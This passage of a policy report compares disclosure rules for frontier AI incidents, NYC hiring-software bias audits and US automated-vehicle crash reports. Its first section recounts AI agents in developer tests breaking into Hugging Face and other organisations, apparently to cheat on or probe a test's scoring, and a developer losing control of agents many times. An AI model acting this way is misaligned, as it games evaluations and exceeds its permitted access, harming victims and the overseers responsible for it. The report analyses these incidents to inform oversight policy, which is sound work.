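Anthropic's breaches appear further from meeting the definition. Reuters did not describe them individually, but *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported that they happened during misconfigured evaluations. A model that reaches a real company because its developer set up a test badly has not necessarily deceived anyone. The access to the Australian Medicare portal and the Gemini test would also have to involve physical injury, catastrophic harm or deception of the developer,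 because unauthorised access alone would not be enough.

SB 53 uses a broader definition in its protections for employees who report dangers. Under that definition, the theft of a model's weights counts if it damages property, even if nobody is hurt. The Legislature could have used the same wording for developers but chose to give them a narrower duty.

### When the developers, the victims and the public found out

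The table gives the known dates in 2026. Where only the month of an event is available, the delay is a range from the shortest possible to the longest.

| Event | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the victim or a government knew | When the public learned, and from whom | Delay before the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face knew by 16 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face; 21 July, from OpenAI, that its agents were responsible | 5 days from the start of the attack; 10 days for OpenAI's role |
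| Access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme | June | – | – | – | – |
| Breaches of three organisations by Anthropic's models | From April | By 30 July | – | 30 July, from Anthropic | 91–120 days from the earliest evaluation |
| Test of Google's Gemini | May | – | – | Confirmed in September | 93–152 days until confirmation |

The dates for Hugging Face come mainly from *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) and *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Fortune, 2026). Calculating a delay for the Medicare portal would require knowing when the developer noticed the access and when Australian officials heard about it.

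The Hugging Face attack became public quickly because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced it, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI then told the public within a day. Its statement came before any of the relevant laws would have required a confidential report, even if they had all applied. Counted from 20 July, the deadlines would have been 23 July in New York, 25 July under the European rules for cybersecurity breaches and 4 August in California.

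OpenAI discovered its role nine days after the attack began, and took much less time to announce it. If Bonta is right that the company overlooked signs of the escape, a shorter reporting deadline would have made little difference compared with better monitoring.

The Anthropic and Gemini delays are longer, but they do not show how long either company knew about an incident before disclosing it. Anthropic may have discovered its breaches in April or shortly before it announced them. Its announcement came nine days after OpenAI's. OpenAI's disclosure might have led Anthropic to check its own tests, but the timing alone cannot establish that.

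No frontier AI law required any of these announcements. SB 53 was in force throughout, but it requires developers to report incidents to the state and does not require anyone to publish the reports. The RAISE Act had not taken effect. The European Code requires companies to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where necessary to manage serious risks, but it has no equivalent rule for incidents. Other laws may require an organisation to notify people whose personal data an intruder has exposed, but the notice need not explain what an AI agent did or why its developer failed to stop it.

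### What readers did with the disclosures

No one appears to have published a count of how many people read OpenAI's statements or reports, or a survey of how well readers understood them. The evidence consists of what specialists, journalists and officials did next.

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, published their own reports the same day. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. According to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), OpenAI had said that its AI was looking for secret information it could use to cheat on the test. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored, and were less interested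 in stealing the answers. METR had enough access to refine OpenAI's account, which a member of the public could not have done from the July statement alone.

Some basic facts remained unclear after the reviews. In November, Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) still referred to "dozens" of agents, while Bonta's office spoke of hundreds. Engadget also noted that the public did not know exactly which models had taken part, because OpenAI had named GPT-5.6 but described the other only as a more capable, unreleased model.

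Some readers may also have misunderstood the setting. OpenAI had said that it was testing the models internally. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* stated that OpenAI "released an experimental artificial intelligence model" in July, which most people would take to mean that the public could use it. This is a single press release, and the wording may be careless, but it suggests that officials can get the main facts wrong even after a company has published them.

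Specialists also disagreed about what the incident meant. *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, published by the progressive news site Common Dreams, noted that many outlets had described the models as "going rogue". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that the models were working on a task OpenAI had given them, with access it had allowed. She thought this description led people to confuse autonomy with a badly designed goal. Bonta later made a related point in court and in public, blaming the company's culture and dismissing science-fiction accounts of the attack.

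Not everyone praised OpenAI for its openness. David Krueger, founder of the advocacy group Evitable, said he would celebrate when the company stopped endangering him. A frank report can increase trust in a company's honesty while reducing trust in its safety, and a survey question about "trust" alone would not separate the two.

State officials used the disclosures to demand more information. Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states that called on OpenAI for transparency and accountability. Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena on 24 August (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California opened its formal investigation in September and later issued its own subpoena. These inquiries followed public announcements. Officials in Alabama and Pennsylvania would not have seen any confidential report to California's Office of Emergency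 Services unless California, or an agency it had told, passed the information on.

On 4 September, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, who wrote their states' frontier AI laws, asked the leading companies to go beyond reporting by negotiating an agreement on the pace of development and letting third parties verify it. They said AI would probably advance faster than governments could respond, though they did not see the agreement as a replacement for government action.

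OpenAI also strengthened its safeguards and, on 16 September, published a framework for disclosing incidents. According to Reuters, the company promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". That is a much lower threshold for disclosure than SB 53's, but the promise is voluntary, so OpenAI can withdraw it. As with OpenAI's request for a stronger state law, the attack itself may explain these changes better than its publication does.

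### The argument over confidential reports

California's Legislature had to justify restricting the public's right to see government records, and it said that incident reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or "compromise the response to an incident". A report can describe a weakness that the developer, the victim or other organisations have not yet fixed. Publishing it within 15 days could help someone repeat the attack.

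Companies may also write more frankly if they do not expect their words to be quoted in a lawsuit. The European Code addresses this problem by stating that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Developers have reason to worry, because Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosures against the company. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that the lawsuit singled out his company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Other companies will disclose less if those that disclose the most also face the most lawsuits.

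However, companies may not be candid even when they disclose information confidentially. According to the complaint quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI gave investigators "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Bonta's office said that OpenAI had admitted losing control of agents at least 80 times during testing. On this account, the state knew little more than the public did, despite its power to issue subpoenas.

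These are one side's allegations, and Pusateri says the company has dealt constructively with Bonta's office. An investigation that may end in a lawsuit is also a poor test of confidential reporting, because the company has good reason to be guarded. A fairer test would compare developers' reports to the Office of Emergency Services with what later became known, but only officials could do that at present.

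A confidential report also has very few readers, so its value depends largely on whether they have the time and skill to use it. The experts who led the drafting of the European safety chapter supported a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and complained that its staff constantly faced urgent deadlines. Ziosi and colleagues wrote that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

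Public disclosure reaches people outside government. OpenAI said it had released its preliminary findings to help defenders understand what had happened and what current models could do. Other companies could then check their systems for similar activity, and other developers could review their own tests. The Hugging Face case offers some support for disclosing incidents publicly. OpenAI's July statement began with Hugging Face's announcement and then gave the result of OpenAI's own investigation. If Hugging Face had told only a government office, OpenAI might have taken longer to link the incident to its agents, although it might also have found their activity in its own records.

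Readers can also check published reports against each other. Hugging Face, OpenAI, METR and Redwood each gave an account of the same attack. When all the accounts go to officials in confidence, outsiders cannot spot contradictions between them or find out that a victim was never told about the attack.

The two sides disagree less about a short notice than about a full report. A public notice could give the date of the incident, when the developer discovered it, the type of organisation affected, whether anyone was harmed and what the developer changed, without explaining the method of attack. Officials could receive the technical details immediately and require the public notice once the weakness was fixed. New York may be able to adopt such a rule without passing another law. Mondaq (2026), a legal commentary site, reports that the new office may add reporting or publication requirements,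 including requirements for information after a critical safety incident.

A notice would probably have to cover more than the current definition of a critical safety incident does. If most break-ins fall outside that definition, publishing the existing reports would still leave out most break-ins.

### State summaries and enforcement

California's first annual summary is not due until 1 January 2027. In August 2026, neither the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* page nor Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* listed one.

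The summary will contain anonymised and combined information about the incidents the office has reviewed. Officials must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It will be difficult to keep the summary both anonymous and informative because so few companies build models of this kind. The European chapter's drafters assumed its obligations would cover only about 5 to 15 providers, and California's computing threshold is ten times higher. A sentence about hundreds of agents attacking an AI hosting company would immediately identify OpenAI, even without the company's name. Publishing only the number of incidents would protect the company but teach readers very little.

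The state's figure could also mislead readers into concluding that nothing had gone wrong. The office might report no critical safety incidents for a year in which, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta counted 80 known incidents at one developer. Both figures could be correct because they count different things.

No penalty for failing to report an incident under SB 53 appears to have been made public. New York's maximum penalty will match California's $1 million for a first violation and rise to $3 million for each later one. Bonta sued under older laws rather than SB 53, and Engadget reported that he is seeking $2,500 per violation. He may have judged that the attack did not meet SB 53's definition, or that the older laws gave him a better chance of getting a court to order changes to how OpenAI tests its models.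 Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, so outsiders cannot use one to find out whether OpenAI reported the attack to the state.

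## Published bias audits of hiring software in New York City

New York City's law on hiring software relies on public disclosure, whereas California and New York State receive incident reports in confidence. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain software to screen applicants must have it tested every year for bias by race and sex, post a summary of the results online and tell applicants about the software. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial software. The city has enforced it since 5 July 2023, long enough for researchers to look for the audits and for state officials to examine the enforcement.

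### What employers must do

The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, rank or classify candidates and that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. It applies to both early screening and final decisions in hiring and promotion.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the employer is responsible for obtaining the audit, even if it rents the software from another company. The auditor must be independent of both, but does not need the city's approval. The published summary must give the date of the audit, the source of the data and the results for each group. Employers post the audits in the employment section of their own websites, or link to them from there, and do not send them to a central register.

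At least 10 business days before using the software, employers must tell applicants which qualifications or characteristics it assesses. They can put this notice in the job advertisement, send it by post or email, or publish a general notice on their website.

Under Local Law 144, an employer with a poor audit result can keep using the software. Other laws prohibit discrimination, but this one requires only the audit and the disclosures, with penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law's benefits therefore depend on what people do with the information. An applicant who sees a poor result might apply elsewhere, and employers who lose good applicants might demand fairer software.

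Applicants do not have a general right to ask for a human reviewer instead of the software. The notice must include instructions for requesting a reasonable accommodation under other laws, for example because of a disability. However, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, describes a right to "opt out" by requesting an alternative selection process. If a law firm and the city describe the right differently, applicants may well be unsure whether refusing the software means giving up their chance at the job.

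### How the impact ratio works

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often the software favours different groups. Under the rule DCWP (2023) adopted, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who advance, and divides it by the rate of the most selected group. When software scores applicants instead of deciding who advances, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group who score above the median.

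Federal regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a discriminatory effect that deserves investigation. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

Suppose a large employer's software screens 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 300 of the men and 270 of the women advance. The selection rates are 30% and 27%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.27 ÷ 0.30 = 0.90. The other rows of the table, also invented, show how an impact ratio can mislead.

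| Case | Men who advance | Women who advance | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large employer | 300 of 1,000 | 270 of 1,000 | 0.90 |
| Small employer | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both employers combined | 340 of 1,100 | 290 of 1,100 | 0.85 |
| Large employer, with 500 more women who did not state their sex and did not advance | 300 of 1,000 | 270 of 1,500 | 0.60 |

The small employer's software selects men twice as often as women. But auditors may combine records from several employers that use the same software, and the combined ratio of 0.85 looks acceptable. The small employer could publish this audit as its own because it contributed some of the data. An employer using the software for the first time could rely on an audit that contains none of its data.

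The last row shows a worst-case calculation for people the audit left out. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. Of these audits, 83% lacked race or sex data for some applicants. Where the number of such applicants was available, the researchers made the same kind of calculation and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that these applicants were spread across the groups in the same proportions as everyone else.

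Even with complete data, the ratio doesn't measure whether the software picks the people who would do the job best, or whether human recruiters would be fairer. A ratio based on the median score also reveals little about an employer that interviews only the top 5% of applicants. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often removes Native Americans and Pacific Islanders. The law does not require tests for bias by age or disability.

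Some audits use test data instead of data from real applicants. The rules permit this when an employer has too few records, and 16% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected relied on test data. In some of these, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results may be unrelated to how the software treats people. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also raised concerns about the law's data requirements, the groups it covers and its use of impact ratios. They work for Eticas, a company that developed a tool to automate these audits.

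### The search of 391 employers

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to look for audits and notices as a job seeker might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers checked the students' findings. Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation that took part in the study, then emailed employers to ask whether the team had missed anything.

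The researchers checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 notices (3%). Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. Only 11 employers had published both documents in a form that complied with the law as the researchers understood it.

The sample came largely from companies that had hired Cornell students, so it favours professional jobs and may not represent the city's shops, restaurants and warehouses. The student investigators did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

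These counts do not show how many employers broke the law, because employers judge for themselves whether the law covers them. Under DCWP's rules, software "substantially assists" a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Consumer Reports' *New Research* gives the example of a company that uses AI to analyse a candidate's voice and body language. If the company gives a couple of other factors equal weight, the law does not apply. Two employers can therefore use the same software but have different duties, and outsiders cannot see how their managers weigh the results.

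Wright and colleagues listed seven possible reasons for a missing document:

- The employer does not use this kind of software.
- It uses the software but does not know about the law.
- It has decided that the law does not cover its software.
- It is still looking for an auditor or waiting for the audit.
- It has an audit but has decided not to publish it.
- It has an audit and sends the notice to applicants privately.
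- It has published the documents where they are hard to find.

Some employers that have not published an audit are acting lawfully and others are not. Researchers call this "null compliance", a situation in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many of the others are breaking the law.

Of the 26 employers that replied to the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another wrote that it used such software elsewhere but had chosen not to use it for jobs in New York City, in order to comply. The law may therefore be the reason that employer's audit was missing.

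By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had still found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. According to an industry report they cited, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. These figures don't show how many companies failed to comply, because the law may not cover much of this software.

### Why so few employers posted an audit

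For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other specialists about the law. Most of the auditors approved of its aims but did not think it worked well. Several blamed its definition of the software it covers. Interviewees who knew how the law was written said software vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken that definition. In January 2023 public comments, civil-society groups warned that employers would use the definition's phrase "substantially assist" to declare themselves exempt. Industry groups wanted to keep the phrase, and the city kept it.

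Auditors also described practical obstacles. Clients asked whether an audit was a good use of their resources. Even a willing employer often needed data from its software vendor, which had no duty under the law and might worry about revealing trade secrets. One auditor said that getting vendors to cooperate was among the biggest obstacles to compliance and that the auditor's team had to be quite aggressive to get the data.

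Publishing an audit can also create legal risk, because an impact ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant sue. Wright and colleagues calculated that the fine for non-compliance could reach $547,500 a year, while a federal case or private lawsuit could cost much more. A company's lawyers might therefore advise it to risk the fine. Wright and colleagues also report that several auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* said clients had paid for an audit of software covered by the law and then declined to post it. One employer had withdrawn a published report with impact ratios below 0.8 for two groups. It did not respond to the researchers, and may have stopped using the software in the city.

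The published results are some evidence that employers withhold unfavourable audits. Auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Yet only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues examined were below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

However, 53% of the audits in Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible, because each audit contains many ratios and a single low one puts the whole audit in the 53%. But the 53% figure also means that many employers and vendors did publish results that might worry a lawyer, so fear of lawsuits probably does not explain all the missing audits.

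### Whether applicants could find and understand the audits

The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, often without success. Employers had put the documents in website footers, FAQs, drop-down menus and PDFs. Of the documents that students recorded as possible audit reports, 31% were bias audits. Others were privacy notices, diversity reports or audits of something else. The students were told to record anything plausible, so the low share probably overstates their confusion.

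Wright and colleagues judged that none of the 13 different reports they collected explained enough for an applicant to make an informed decision. The reports were mostly tables, and auditors do not have to explain that a lower ratio means a more unequal result. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules do not settle how auditors should communicate such technical findings.

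This is the researchers' assessment of the documents, and they did not test whether applicants understood them. Neither their study nor *Auditing the Audits* measured how many applicants had opened an audit. The students are an imperfect substitute for applicants because they had training and knew what they were looking for. An applicant who has never heard of the law would probably do worse.

Some companies and news stories made claims that could give readers too much confidence in the software. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". Gerchick and colleagues noted that the public version of the audit did not appear to state how many applicants were in each group. In another audit, the auditor declared that the software had "passed" even though the vast majority of applicants had no demographic data. Early news stories said companies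 would have to prove their software was free of racial and gender bias, which the law does not require.

The identifiable readers are mainly researchers and campaigners. For *Auditing the Audits*, a team that included staff of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) spent hundreds of hours finding and processing the reports. In late 2023, some of its members set up a public list of the audits they had found. They also saved copies, because employers and auditors sometimes replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address.

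### The Comptroller's audit and the city's reply

The city relied on this outside work when it checked employers. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller found that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper.

DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The article appears on the blog of DCI Consulting, a firm that conducts such audits. Several of the 17 could belong to the same company, but the gap is still large. DCWP had neither followed its own formal review procedure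 nor consulted the city's technology office.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) took the 32 companies it reviewed from Cornell and ACLU lists of employers with published audits. Its review therefore could not uncover employers that had published nothing. To find those, the city relied mostly on complaints from the public.

Complaints were unlikely to fill the gap. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to 311, the city's information and complaints line, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Timko and Schmidt describe the number of real complaints as "extremely low" but give no figure. In 2024, Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints.

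The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection asks complainants for the name and type of the software, details of the job and any notice they received. An applicant whose employer has published nothing may not know that software was involved, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers are complying.

The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, stronger reviews of audits and more use of the city's technical experts. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding violations without them. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller's staff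 had identified.

In April 2026, Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) reported that the agency was taking a tougher approach under its new commissioner, Sam Levine. That could lead to more action against employers, but it does not show that the agency has acted under Local Law 144. The city has also adopted Local Law 25 of 2026 (New York City Council, *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report*, 2026), which orders research into how algorithmic tools affect employees, though its title does not mention applicants.

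### The first step to fail

Local Law 144 changed some employers' conduct. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the work had led clients to think about the responsible use of AI, and another saw it as a chance to change an organisation. Auditors sell this kind of advice, so they have an interest in thinking it useful. But Wright and colleagues also considered this the law's most likely benefit, because an audit makes employers measure what their software does and discuss whether they need it. Researchers do not know whether discrimination has fallen, and they cannot follow the results over time without a central collection of complete and comparable audits.

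Applicants couldn't read most of the audits, probably mainly because employers hadn't published them, though poor placement made the problem worse. Of the 26 employers that replied to emails from Consumer Reports, only two supplied an audit that the search had missed, while 23 said the law did not cover them. The sample is small and self-selected, but it suggests that most of the missing audits were not simply hidden on a website.

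Wright and colleagues recommend that the law cover any software that gives applicants a simplified score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Like Gerchick and colleagues, they also want a central public collection of audits in a standard format. This would spare applicants the search, but under the current definition an employer could still decide that it had nothing to submit. Officials could at least check that decision if employers that use such software had to file either an audit or a statement of why they are exempt.

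## Crash reports from automated vehicles

American makers of automated vehicles have less freedom than New York City's employers to decide whether a disclosure rule covers them. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), names the companies that must report crashes, receives all the reports and publishes them in files that anyone can download. Outsiders therefore don't have to search for the reports, but they can still easily misread them.

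### What companies must report

The duty to report crashes comes from Standing General Order 2021-01, which NHTSA first sent to 108 companies in June 2021, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, as in a robotaxi. It also covers Level 2 driver-assistance systems, which can steer and control speed together but require the driver to pay attention throughout.

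A crash is reportable only if the system was engaged at some point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. A company therefore cannot omit a crash on the grounds that its software returned control to the driver just before impact.

| What happened in the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital for treatment, an air bag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
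| A vehicle had to be towed away | Report within 5 days | No report for this reason alone |
| Property damage probably above $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report for this reason alone |
| Less damage, but the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report for this reason alone |

The deadline runs from the day the company receives notice of the crash. An allegation in a news story, complaint or lawsuit counts as notice even if the company has not verified it. Companies that report late, incompletely or untruthfully face civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

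Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation software, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative of the crash. NHTSA also removes personal information. It withholds the last six digits of the vehicle's identification number and gives the month of the crash but not the day.

The three items are among the most useful for judging whether the software was at fault. Without them, a reader may learn that a car hit a cyclist on a wet road at night, but not that the software failed to recognise the bicycle. State governments also see only the public version, because federal law prevents NHTSA from giving them the redacted material.

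### The changes of June 2025

NHTSA kept the order's basic structure but significantly eased some of the duties, as the law firm Sidley explained in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Some people had expected the Trump administration to repeal the order. Some reports that were previously due within one day are now due within five. NHTSA also added the $1,000 damage threshold, shortened the form and stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash unless they have different information.

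The previous version also required companies with no crashes to file a monthly report saying so. NHTSA dropped this requirement to save work, so when a company files nothing, the public can no longer tell whether it had no crashes or failed to report them. New York City's missing hiring audits posed the same problem. NHTSA is better placed than the city was to tell the difference, because it has a list of the companies and compares their reports with police reports, news stories and consumer complaints.

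In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports objected most strongly to the new rule on towing, under which companies no longer have to report a Level 2 crash merely because the car had to be towed. If a driver-assistance system steers a car into a ditch and wrecks it, but no air bag deploys and nobody goes to hospital, the crash will not appear in the data. NHTSA defended the 2025 changes as a whole by saying that the crashes they removed had seldom led to follow-up, or had happened in circumstances where the automation was unlikely to have contributed much.

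In May 2026, NHTSA answered fourteen public comments in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). It decided against further changes to the order for now and asked for approval to continue collecting reports for three years. The reporting duty lasts three years from April 2025, and NHTSA is drafting a regulation that would make it permanent.

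### Why the number of crashes misleads

Between 16 June and 31 December 2025, companies reported 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving Level 2 systems, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). The figures do not show which technology is safer, because robotaxi operators have to report minor damage and makers of Level 2 systems do not. Companies also do not have to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel.

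The makers also differ in how much they know about their vehicles' crashes. Robotaxis carry many cameras and sensors, and their operators usually learn of a crash at once. Level 2 cars generally belong to private owners. Some send crash data to the manufacturer automatically, but with others the manufacturer may hear of a crash only if the owner complains, and the owner may not mention that driver assistance was on. On its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page, where it publishes the data, NHTSA warns that a company may report more crashes simply because it has better crash data.

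The following figures are invented. The four companies' crashes all meet the reporting threshold that applies to them.

| Company | Miles driven | Crashes that happened | Crashes the company learns of and reports | Reported per million miles | Actual per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, robotaxis | 40 million | 80 | 80 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B, robotaxis | 2 million | 10 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
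| C, Level 2, cars send data | 1 billion | 1,000 | 950 | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| D, Level 2, relies on owners | 1 billion | 2,000 | 400 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

B's robotaxis crash two and a half times as often per mile as A's. A's had eight times as many crashes in total, so a headline based on the raw counts would make A's record look worse.

Adjusting for mileage does not solve the problem for C and D. D's cars crash twice as often as C's, but D reports fewer than half as many crashes because it learns of only one in five. If D started collecting data automatically, its reported crashes would rise from 400 to nearly 2,000 without its cars becoming less safe. A reader who punished D for the increase would discourage it from finding out about crashes.

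Even an accurate crash rate per mile can mislead, because motorway miles involve fewer pedestrians and junctions than city miles. A company could improve its rate by moving its vehicles to easier roads. Comparisons with human drivers are also difficult, because people do not report minor collisions, such as scraping a parked car, to a federal agency.

In its first published figures, released in June 2022, NHTSA reported that Tesla accounted for 273 of 392 crashes involving driver assistance over roughly ten months. News outlets widely reported that share, about 70%. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, so better detection may explain part of the gap between Tesla and other makers.

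In its replies to the 2026 comments, NHTSA declined to collect mileage. It described the order as an early-warning mechanism for finding defects, not a programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. It also said that reporting mileage would add to companies' work and that investigators can ask for it when they need it. That is a reasonable answer for an agency that can demand more information, but NHTSA also publishes the data for the public, who can't. The agency said it would consider ways of presenting the data that help people review them.

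### California's disengagement reports

California used a different measure. For years it required companies testing automated vehicles to report annually on disengagements, when the automated system hands over to the test driver or someone switches it off. Companies also reported their test mileage, so journalists could divide the miles by the disengagements and rank the companies.

Unlike the federal crash counts, this measure had a denominator, but the events it counted were a poor guide to danger. Companies had to report all deactivations of the automated mode, including precautionary and routine ones, according to the *Final Statement of Reasons* from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses automated vehicles in the state.

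Suppose two companies each test for a million miles. The first tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel unsure, and they do so 200 times, or once every 5,000 miles. Ten of those takeovers prevent a crash. The second tells its drivers to wait until a collision looks likely. They take over 50 times, or once every 20,000 miles, and 30 of those takeovers prevent a crash. The second company looks four times better on the published measure, although its software made three times as many dangerous mistakes.

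The measure also rewarded the wrong behaviour, because a company could improve its figure by testing on quiet roads or by discouraging its drivers from intervening. Discouraging intervention would make the tests more dangerous.

On 28 April 2026, California approved new rules that drop disengagement reporting. In *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the California DMV concluded that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The department had complained in an earlier *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* that companies over-reported routine deactivations unrelated to safety.

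Companies must now report a takeover only if the test driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that stopped the system from driving reliably. This removes most of the noise but gives companies more discretion, because they have to decide whether the driver reacted to a fault or was being careful. A company that wanted to report fewer takeovers could classify doubtful cases as caution.

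The new rules also expand reporting on collisions, hard braking, vehicles that become stuck and miles travelled, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Reporting duties depend on the company's permit and on whether the vehicle needs a driver, as Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains. If California publishes the mileage in a usable form, outsiders will be able to calculate some of the rates that they cannot calculate from the federal data.

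### Who uses the reports

The most important reader is NHTSA itself. Before 2021 it learned of crashes from the news, the police or companies that chose to tell it. NHTSA says that between June 2025 and July 2026, its discussions with companies about the crashes they reported contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. The agency is judging its own programme, and some of these problems might have been found without the reports. Even so, a recall changes a company's products, and few other AI disclosures can be linked to such a change.

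Crash reports helped prompt NHTSA to investigate Tesla in October 2024. The agency identified four reported crashes in which cars using Tesla's Full Self-Driving software had entered areas of poor visibility from conditions such as sun glare, fog or dust. One of the cars had killed a pedestrian. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

The four crashes mattered because they resembled one another, which investigators could notice without knowing how many miles the cars had driven. So few crashes would be almost useless for ranking companies. To find such a pattern, a reader needs to know how each crash happened. NHTSA can read the full narratives, but outside researchers may find them redacted.

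State officials and insurers also take an interest in the data. The transport departments of Texas and Virginia and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, commented on the order in 2026. They were among the commenters who raised concerns about confidential information in the published reports or about whether outsiders could check that the reports were accurate and complete. Some commenters asked NHTSA to make the database more useful for research. Insurers can also use their own claims records, which cover a different set of crashes and don't depend on carmakers' reports to the regulator.

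California officials can restrict a company's operations without waiting for a recall. In November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways after recent incidents, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, Associated Press). Officials also hear of incidents from the police, the news and the public, not only from companies, so the ban alone doesn't show that crash reports work.

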